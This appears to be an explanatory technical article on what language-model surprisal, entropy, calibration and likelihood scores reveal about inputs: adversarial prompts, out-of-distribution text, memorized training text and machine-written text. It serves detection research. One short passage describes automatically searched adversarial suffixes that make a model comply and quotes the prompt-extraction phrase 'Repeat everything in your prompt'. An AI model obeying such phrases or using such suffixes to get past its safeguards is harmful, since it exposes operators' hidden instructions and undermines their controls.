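# What a language model's predictive uncertainty reveals about its input: adversarial prompts, distribution shift, memorized text and machine-written text

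## What do a language model's probabilities say about the text it reads?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A chatbot writes by predicting a next token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The model can also process text from any other source, such as a news story or a page of Russian. It assigns a probability to each token in turn, and we can use these probabilities to compute how predictable the text was and how uncertain the model was at each step.

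Researchers use these scores as evidence about where a text came from. Some want to catch adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model break its rules. Others want to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the model's training data. Others attempt membership inference, which means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. There is also a large literature on detecting whether a model wrote a text. All of this work uses the same few quantities, most of which go back to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948.

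### Scoring a text in one pass

Take a text of $L$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_L$. At position $i$ the model looks at everything before it, $x_{<i}$, and returns a distribution $p(\cdot \mid x_{<i})$ over its whole vocabulary $V$. When a model writes, it has to do this one step at a time, because each token depends on the last. When the text already exists, the model can handle all positions in parallel. Chatbots do this with every request: before the first word of the answer, the model runs once over the user's whole input, a stage that engineers call prefill. As Zhang, Dong and colleagues explain in *The Model's Tell* (2026), prefill yields a next-token distribution for every input position except the first, and two common serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, expose the log-probabilities directly. (The first token has nothing before it. One fix is to put a special start marker in front of the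 text.)

Computing a score takes one forward pass and no generation. The model that supplies the probabilities is called the scoring model, and it can be different from the model under attack or the model that wrote the text.

The basic unit is **surprisal**, the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$s_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, for a total of 7 bits and a mean of 1.75 bits per token.

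**Perplexity** is the exponential of that mean:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} s_i\Big) \ \text{in nats, or } 2^{\text{mean surprisal}} \text{ in bits}$$

The perplexity in the example is $2^{1.75}$, or about 3.4. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a perplexity of $k$ means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among $k$ equally likely options. The minimum is 1, when the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1.

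Because perplexity is based on an average over tokens, one unlikely token raises it a lot in a short text and very little in a long one. Changing the 1/8 in the example to 1/1024 raises the perplexity from 3.4 to 11.3. The same change in a text of 400 tokens raises it by about 1%.

### Surprise and expected surprise

Surprisal depends on which token came next. **Entropy** does not. It is the surprisal that the model expects before it sees the next token, averaged over its own predictions:

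$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

Entropy is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, and reaches its maximum, $\log |V|$, when every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that maximum is about 15.6 bits.

A token's surprisal can be higher or lower than the entropy of the prediction. If a model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. The most likely token has a surprisal of 1 bit, which is below the entropy, while each of the 1/8 tokens has a surprisal of 3 bits, which is 1.25 bits above it. The gap can be larger when the model is confident. With 97% on one token and 1% on each of three others, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, but any of the three unlikely tokens has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. High surprisal therefore means that a confident prediction failed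 if the entropy was low, but it may mean only that the passage was open-ended if the entropy was high.

This distinction matters more when a model reads text than when it writes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured both quantities on answers for which the model always emitted its likeliest token, and found them closely correlated. They may not be in text written by someone else, where the next token may not be the one the model ranks likeliest.

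What average surprisal should one expect, then, on text from a given source? Let $q$ be the distribution that the tokens really come from and $p$ the model's prediction. The average is the **cross-entropy**, and it splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The first part, $H(q)$, is the source's own unpredictability, which no model can remove. The second is the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, the extra surprisal from predicting with $p$ when the true distribution is $q$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. Training a language model lowers its cross-entropy on the training data toward the minimum, $H(q)$.

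The running example shows why a mismatch is hard to read off a score. Keep the model's prediction at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8, and let the source pick all four tokens equally often. The average surprisal is 2.25 bits, made up of 2 bits of entropy in the source and 0.25 bits of divergence. That is above the 1.75 bits the model expected, as one would hope. Now let the source always pick the model's favorite token. The divergence is four times larger, a full bit, and yet the average surprisal falls to 1 bit. This source is further from the model's predictions and looks easier. (Text that a model samples from its own distribution tends to land near the expected value, in what information theorists call the typical set. Strange text can miss it on either side.)

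If a model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match observed frequencies, surprisal and entropy are equal on average. A lasting gap between them suggests that the model's predictions do not fit the text.

Some detectors of machine-written text use a version of cross-entropy in which both distributions come from models. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) computes this cross-entropy at each position and averages the results to score the text. One model, $p_1$, replaces $q$ in the formula above, and a second model, $p_2$, replaces $p$. The score is therefore the average surprisal that $p_2$ would assign to tokens drawn from $p_1$'s predictions at each position. As before, it splits into the entropy of $p_1$ and the divergence between the two models.

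### Four causes, two directions

An adversarial suffix is a string that an automated search finds and adds to a request so that a model will comply with it. The basic search rewards only compliance, so the suffix need not resemble ordinary language, and surprisal should go up. This expectation doesn't apply to the many attacks written in plain words. For example, the attacks on hidden instructions that Zhang and colleagues collected include "Repeat everything in your prompt", which is ordinary English.

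Unfamiliar text should also raise surprisal. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, gives the general rule that the more a text resembles the training data, the lower its perplexity. The guide adds that perplexity on the training data itself can be extremely low, possibly close to 1 if the model is powerful enough to memorize long sequences. Memorized text, meaning training text that a model can reproduce word for word or almost word for word, should therefore lower the scores.

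Machine-written text should also score low because of how models choose tokens. Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, describe the two most popular methods. Top-k sampling draws from the $k$ likeliest tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set total. Both exclude improbable tokens that human writers sometimes use, so the resulting text tends to have low perplexity and low entropy, at least by the probabilities of the model that wrote it.

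Rewriting by newer models still lowers perplexity, by varying amounts. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three AI systems rewrote personal narratives, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was used to measure perplexity. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Perplexity fell in all three cases even though GPT-2 had written none of the text, but Gemini's shift was too small to be of much use for judging a single document.

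A model's predictive entropy can be much lower on its own writing than on other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. This gap overstates the effect of authorship, because the chat answers had chat formatting and the web text did not. In a fairer test, five models answered the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers in the same format. Every model still had its lowest entropy on its own answers, by 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of around 70 billion parameters and by close to zero for models of around 2 billion.

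Adversarial prompts and distribution shift should raise surprisal, while memorization and machine authorship should lower it, so a score alone cannot identify the cause. A very predictable passage could be a famous poem or a chatbot's essay. In *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) proved that the same statistic is optimal for detecting machine-written text and for membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data. The statistic is the ratio of the probability the model gives a text to the text's probability among human writing in general. The proof assumes a model that fits its training data perfectly, whereas real models usually train on their data only once. But the experiments also suggest that the tasks overlap. Koike and colleagues ran seven membership inference methods and five detectors of machine-written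 text on both tasks, and the methods' rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of about 0.7. Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, did best on both. One tool can therefore serve both purposes, but the overlap makes it harder to tell whether a predictable text was memorized or machine-written.

### Genre, language and length

Ordinary properties of a text, such as genre, also change the scores, sometimes by more than the causes researchers are looking for. In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 on four genres of English and got perplexities of 73 for academic writing, 89 for news, 108 for fiction and 134 for conversation. The rise from academic writing to conversation is about 0.88 bits per token. In *Voice Under Revision*, which used the same small model, the largest effect of AI rewriting was a fall of about 0.37 bits. The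 set-ups differ, since Momen and colleagues scored each sentence on its own, but a detector that ignores genre is clearly unreliable.

A model's perplexity can be lower in a language it was not trained on. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) reports that GPT-2, which learned from English, has a perplexity of 49.77 on English sentences and 9.45 on their Russian counterparts. The cause is the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. It has few entries for Cyrillic, so it splits Russian into fragments, some as small as single bytes, and many of these are easy to predict from the fragment before. The figures imply about 25 tokens for an average English sentence and about 110 for a Russian one. Summed over the sentence, the surprisal is higher in Russian, as expected, at 249 nats compared with 99 in English. On a grammar test, the same model scored 97% in English and 43% in Russian, slightly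 worse than guessing.

A partial remedy is to divide the total surprisal by a measure of text length that does not depend on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces this idea to Shannon, who measured English in bits per letter in 1951. The common unit today is bits per byte, the total surprisal divided by the number of bytes in the text. It allows a rough comparison of models with different tokenizers on the same text. It does not make languages comparable, because some scripts need three bytes for a character where English needs one.

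Perplexity also depends on a text's length. In 2022, *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* showed that perplexity varied widely among good sentences of fewer than 25 tokens and fell as texts grew longer. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reported that putting a long run of nonsense words in front of a normal Chinese sentence lowered the perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85. Better models still have this problem. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that, even with a 13-billion-parameter model, short sentences had high perplexity for lack of context, while a passage of mere repetition had one of the lowest perplexities. Careful experiments control for length, as Wang and colleagues did by trimming each pair of human and machine texts to the same number of tokens before scoring them.

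Another response is to score the text with two models and take the ratio of the likelihoods they assign to it. The log of this ratio is the difference between the two total surprisals, so anything that raises both equally cancels out.

### How to judge a detector

A score becomes a detector once someone sets a threshold and flags every item beyond it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of target items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-target items that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

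Suppose three adversarial prompts have scores of 9, 7 and 4, and four ordinary prompts have scores of 8, 3, 2 and 1. A detector that flags every score of 4 or higher catches all three attacks (TPR 100%) but also flags one ordinary prompt (FPR 25%). If the threshold is raised to 9, it catches one of the three attacks and flags no ordinary prompts. To summarize performance across all thresholds, researchers plot TPR against FPR and take the area under the curve, called the AUROC or AUC. It equals the chance that a random target item scores higher than a random non-target item. In this example, the attack scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

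A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the FPR an application requires. For example, suppose a detector is tested on 100 adversarial prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones. It scores 950 of the ordinary prompts below every attack, but it scores the other 50, which might be code snippets or text in a rare language, above every attack. Its AUROC is 0.95. If the operator can tolerate an FPR of at most 1%, or ten false alarms, the threshold has to be above every attack's score, so the TPR is zero. Many applications need an FPR that low because a false alarm may mean an accusation of cheating, and when targets are rare, even a 1% FPR can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

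*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) urged researchers to report a membership inference attack's true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). Its example was the plain loss score, which for a language model amounts to average surprisal. A high loss was good evidence that an item was not in the training data, but a low loss was "practically useless at inferring membership". Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, found that detectors of machine-written text can also score well overall but perform poorly at a low FPR. On one task, a detector had an AUROC of 0.89 but caught fewer than 20% of machine texts at a 1% FPR, and in some settings the TPR at that level was as low as 0%. With 500 human texts per task, a 1% FPR is only five texts, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but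 sampling error does not explain a drop that large.

Newer work often reports both kinds of figure. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) applied one method to two tasks. On WikiMIA, a widely used but flawed benchmark for membership inference, the method caught 89% of Pythia-12B's training texts at a 10% false positive rate, 79% at 5% and 43% at 1%. With Qwen3-14B as the scoring model, it caught 96% of machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate.

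An FPR is also specific to the population it was measured on. Wang and colleagues' detector had an average AUROC of 0.871 over seven datasets, but only 0.563 on answers to biomedical questions. They attribute this to specialist vocabulary, which gives human writing scores similar to those of machine-written text, and they warn of more false positives on technical prose. The biomedical answers were also much shorter, at about 33 tokens compared with 170 to 200 for most of the other texts, so length may have contributed.

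## Does an uncertain model mean an unfamiliar input?

A language model's predictions can have equally high entropy after "My favorite number is" and after "The atomic number of hafnium is", but for different reasons. The model should be uncertain after the first, because many numbers are reasonable and more training wouldn't reveal which one the writer has in mind. Only 72 is right after the second, so a model that spreads its probability over several numbers hasn't learned the answer.

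Researchers call uncertainty **aleatoric** when it lies in the text and remains however good the model gets. **Epistemic** uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data or a larger model could reduce it. An unfamiliar input should raise epistemic uncertainty, but a small change of wording can also change the uncertainty from one kind to the other. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation, and "Vänern is", which has many.

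### Why one prediction mixes the two

Suppose every sentence in a language ends in "heads" or "tails", and a model always gives each word a probability of 50%. The model's entropy at the last word is 1 bit. If writers choose the ending by flipping a fair coin, the whole bit is aleatoric, and no model could predict the ending better. Now suppose the ending follows from the earlier words by a rule that the model hasn't learned, and each word still turns up half the time. The whole bit is then due to the model's ignorance of the rule. The model's output is the same in both cases, and its probabilities match the word frequencies equally well.

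Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the general rule. Let $X$ be the context, $Y$ the next token and $q_X$ the model's prediction. If the model is calibrated, its average entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[H(q_X)] = H(Y \mid X) + I(Y; X \mid q_X)$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the text's own unpredictability. The other term, a mutual information, measures how much the context could still reveal about the next token beyond the model's prediction. The sum is 1 + 0 for the coin flippers and 0 + 1 for the unlearned rule, but the model's output gives only the total. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, a model that always predicts each word's overall frequency, whatever the context, is also fully calibrated, although it has learned nothing about how words follow one another.

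A stronger model can help distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues ran small and large versions of a language model on the same text. Where the small model was uncertain and the large one was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. The two models' entropies were heavily correlated, so the large model was usually uncertain in the same places. The researchers then took tokens on which the small model had about the same entropy and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations to predict whether the large model would be confident. On Wikipedia text, the classifier's AUROC was above 0.9. The small model's activations therefore contained information, beyond its entropy, about which kind of uncertainty it had.

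That was in 2024, with the original LLaMA models. The method is still in use, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also substitute a reference model's predictions for the truth. Its weakness is that gaps in the reference model's knowledge look like unpredictability in the text.

### What ensembles can and cannot see

The usual way to isolate ignorance is to train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and see whether they disagree. Average the predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ of $M$ models to get $\bar p$. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

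$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose two models each give "heads" and "tails" 50%. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it average entropy. If one model is certain of "heads" and the other is certain of "tails", the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is disagreement. *JUCAL* (2026) compares the first case to doctors who all feel unable to make a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who make contradictory diagnoses. Researchers read the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists out-of-distribution detection among the standard uses of this split.

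Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found more disagreement on unfamiliar text, such as music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checkable proofs, than on ordinary web text. But an ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members share. If both models in the example had missed the same rule and both said 50%, their ignorance would count as average entropy. The curves that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to several families of public models imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by about 24% to 37% and the ignorance that an ensemble misses by about 42% to 53%. As models grow, total ignorance therefore shrinks, and ensembles detect a larger share of what remains. Ensembles also need a lot of compute, and the substitutes that need less are worse because models that share most of their training and branch late disagree much less.

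In practice, aleatoric and epistemic estimates often rise and fall together. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between them across a wide range of methods, and the aleatoric estimates detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as the epistemic ones. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of image classifiers on some classes and tested them on others. Average entropy, the aleatoric estimate, often detected the unseen classes better than disagreement, the epistemic one. Part of the explanation is that when a few models are all very confident, only certain combinations of the two scores are mathematically possible, and in those combinations disagreement is smaller than average entropy.

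### Calibration is a property of averages

Take 100 predictions that a model makes at 80% confidence. If 80 of them are right, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, there is a gap of 0.20. **Expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

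where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall into bin $b$. Add another 100 predictions, made at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. Their gap is 0.05, so the ECE over all 200 is 0.125.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't mean that a model's confidence separates good answers from bad ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. ECE also depends on how the confidence scores are binned.

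Because of the same averaging, calibration guarantees little about a single input. Suppose a model is 80% confident on two kinds of question, and gets every question of one kind right but only 60% of the other. On an equal mix it is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated even though its confidence is wrong for both kinds. On a new dataset with only the harder kind, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.20, as in the first example, though the model hasn't changed.

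Language models are nonetheless well calibrated on familiar text, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60%, it could lower its loss by being a little less confident on all of them. Training to minimize cross-entropy should find such easy improvements. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues checked 45 language models and found that recalibrating them would have lowered their loss by less than 0.34%. But training corrects a model's confidence only on the training data.

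### New data and post-training

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and then tested it on three other question sets.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 92.8% | 6.5% |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 6.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4% |

In every row, accuracy and ECE add up to between 97% and 100%. If the model was overconfident throughout, that sum is its average confidence. Its confidence would then have fallen by only about 2 points between ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, while its accuracy fell by 21. An operator watching only the confidence would hardly have noticed the change of dataset.

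Novelty may not be the main cause, though. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ARC-Challenge itself, its ECE there was still 17.2%. Those questions are harder, and the model was overconfident about them whether or not it had trained on similar ones. Calibration was best early in fine-tuning and then declined, while accuracy barely improved.

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't always rise on new data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older and newer image classifiers. Both became more confident relative to their accuracy when the images changed. The older models were already overconfident, so their ECE rose. The newer ones started out underconfident, so this shift offset their underconfidence, and their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 on a fresh set of test images.

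Calibration can't be reliably repaired in advance either. The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant, chosen to fit familiar data, before turning them into probabilities. It cut the ECE of one of Hekler and colleagues' newer models from 0.094 to 0.016 on familiar images, but raised another model's ECE by 0.034 on badly corrupted images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, temperature scaling left the ECE under heavy cloud essentially unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400.

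Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, has a more consistent effect. OpenAI reported in 2023 that training GPT-4 on human feedback had harmed its calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effect on six newer models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.158. ECE rose much more in some models than in others, from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B but only from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B.

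The type of post-training affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that fine-tuning on example answers, which still minimizes cross-entropy, left the model fairly well calibrated. Further training on preferences between answers, which has a different objective, made its calibration significantly worse. There is little public evidence about the calibration of the best-known chatbots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

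These tests of post-training concern a model's answers, whereas a detector that scores prompts uses the model's predictions about text someone else wrote. Overconfidence in answers doesn't show how far off those predictions are, but it does make it risky to reuse a base model's threshold for its chatbot version.

### Unsure of the label, or unsure of the input?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better calibration would not be enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. It mainly criticizes detectors built on classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. The simplest of these flags an input if the classifier's highest class probability is low. But that probability measures how sure the classifier is about which label to choose, assuming that one of them applies. A classifier for cats and dogs has to divide 100%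 between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can be very confident.

Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently called many of them trucks. Its confidence on dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate dogs from trucks.

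A detector can instead use the network's features, the internal numbers from which the network computes class probabilities, and flag inputs whose features are far from those of the training data. Li and colleagues tested this on a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which was 95% accurate on those classes. Feature distance separated images of dogs from images of the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped.

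To test how much a better distance measure could help, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and OOD images. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody knows in advance what the OOD inputs will be. The oracle still made errors on hard cases, and they treat those errors as the minimum for any method that uses the same features. They also let a distance-based detector keep only the features most useful for a given OOD dataset. This raised its AUROC by over 10 points on average, but the best features for one dataset made detection worse on others.

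Models are also often uncertain about familiar inputs. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show several objects, so more than one label is right. Classifiers are properly unsure about these pictures, even though the pictures come from the same source as the training data. Language models are unsure how to continue "My favorite number is" for the same reason. In ImageNet, confidence scores separated the ambiguous pictures from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

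Li and colleagues tested 14 image models on three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. A confidence threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images missed 66.5% of the OOD images on average. They also tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the threshold set the same way, the detector missed 83% to 88% of examples adapted from a question-answering dataset and 95% to 96% of examples built from image captions. The caption result is no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random. However, the caption examples pose the same task as the training data, so a model that handles them well should usually be confident. Whether they should count as misses depends on what the detector is for.

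Li and colleagues tested the usual remedies too:

- **Modeling ignorance.** They fitted a Bayesian classifier, which averages over many plausible settings of its parameters much as an ensemble averages over models. With more training data, the plausible settings converged and OOD detection got worse. With unlimited data the epistemic uncertainty would vanish, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist.
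- **Outlier exposure.** Here the classifier also trains on sample outliers, for which it must give every class equal probability. This improved detection of most new classes. But accuracy dropped by over 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the classes it was supposed to recognize.
- **An extra "other" class.** They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognized bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice.
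- **Scale.** Even with the features of a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on the hardest dataset.

The argument about ignorance is the most disputable. It works well for a simple classifier, where enough data can determine the parameters. But large networks can fit the same data with many different parameter values, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that neural networks violate the assumptions behind the standard convergence results. In their own small language models, after an early phase, disagreement changed little with more training data.

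A language model's next-token prediction is a classification in which each token in the vocabulary is a class, so the argument also applies to entropy. A model can be very sure of the next token even when the input is strange, for example when the input just repeats itself. Surprisal is different because it depends on the probability of the input itself, although Li and colleagues argue that this has problems too.

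### The case for confidence scores

Li and colleagues describe the highest class probability, a simple confidence score, as highly competitive with more elaborate methods, even on difficult benchmarks. It also tends to improve with the model. Among 54 image models they compared, those with higher accuracy generally had a higher AUROC for OOD detection, though the pattern was weaker among the best models. Training on many varied classes helps because it forces a network to learn more features, some of which will happen to separate unexpected inputs from familiar ones.

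Uncertainty can identify moderately unfamiliar inputs quite well. In Xie and colleagues' tests, an ordinary image classifier separated its familiar classes from two sets of new ones with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87. That would be useful for deciding which inputs to examine first, but much less useful for filtering them automatically, because at a 5% false positive rate the classifier missed around 60% of the new images.

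A detector doesn't need calibrated probabilities either. A model that is overconfident by the same amount everywhere ranks inputs just as well as a calibrated one, so its AUROC is the same. Better calibration may also do little for detection. Xie and colleagues' training method cut that classifier's ECE on familiar images from 3.4% to 0.5% but raised its AUROCs for new classes by less than 0.02.

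## Why can a strange input receive a high probability?

Surprisal avoids the cat-or-dog problem because it measures how probable the input is. A generative model assigns probabilities to whole inputs, and since the 1990s researchers have proposed fitting one to familiar data and flagging any input that gets a low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tried this with image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that it could fail almost completely.

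They trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, and then scored SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs. (An input's likelihood is the probability a model gives it, or the probability density if the data is continuous. High likelihood means low surprisal.)

Their main model was Glow, a "flow" that turns an image into simple random noise through reversible steps. The table gives average surprisal in bits per dimension, which is an image's total surprisal divided by its number of values.

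| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | Strange images | The same strange images, scored by a Glow trained on their own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) | 1.262 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value in the first row adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of scores was shifted, so a few outliers can't explain the gap.

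The same thing happened with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which generate images from a compact code, and with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, much as a language model predicts tokens. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs than to house numbers. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) later reported that image complexity also strongly affects likelihoods in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

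### Simple data has less surprisal to begin with

The decomposition of average surprisal into entropy and divergence holds for whole inputs as well as single tokens. For inputs from a source $q$, scored by a model $p$, the average is $H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use this to explain the failure. Call the training distribution $p^*$. Strange data has a lower average surprisal than familiar data whenever

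$$H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) < H(p^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

The last term is zero for a perfect model, but strange data still looks more probable than the training data if its entropy is lower by more than its divergence from the model. The effect runs in one direction because, when a model trained on simple data scores complex data, the higher entropy and the divergence both raise surprisal.

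The results for Glow fit this account. A source's entropy can't exceed any model's average surprisal on it, so the entropy of the house-number images is at most about 2.057 bits per dimension, the average for a model trained on them. The CIFAR-10 model averages 2.389 bits on the same images, and at least 0.33 of those bits must be divergence. It predicts house numbers worse than the model trained on them, but the images are so simple that its total surprisal is still low.

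Nalisnick and colleagues had a related explanation, based on variance. Suppose a model is a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, and new data has the same mean but variance $s^2$. The average surprisal in nats is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

so the less the new data varies, the more probable it looks. House numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues could raise the likelihood of either collection just by making its images grayer. A single-color image had a surprisal of only 0.589 bits per dimension. The failure doesn't require a deep network either. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted an ordinary multivariate bell curve to CIFAR-10, and its likelihoods separated house numbers from photographs with an AUROC of 0.02,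 which is almost perfectly backwards.

### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

Flip a coin 1,000 times that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable single sequence is all heads, with a surprisal of $1000 \times \log_2(1/0.6)$, or about 737 bits. But nobody would expect to see it. A real sequence has about 600 heads and 400 tails, and its surprisal is about

$$600\log_2\frac{1}{0.6} + 400\log_2\frac{1}{0.4} \approx 971 \text{ bits}$$

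Nearly all real sequences fall within 30 bits of that figure. Each of them is far less probable than the all-heads sequence, but there are about $2^{966}$ sequences with exactly 600 heads and only one with 1,000 heads.

The **typical set** contains the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the source's entropy $H$:

$$\Big|-\frac{1}{N}\log p(x_1,\dots,x_N) - H\Big| \le \epsilon$$

For any fixed tolerance $\epsilon$, the chance that a real sequence falls in this set approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The all-heads sequence is outside the set because its surprisal is too low. Image models behave similarly. An all-black image had the highest likelihood of all the inputs that Nalisnick and colleagues tested on their FashionMNIST model, but the model never generated one.

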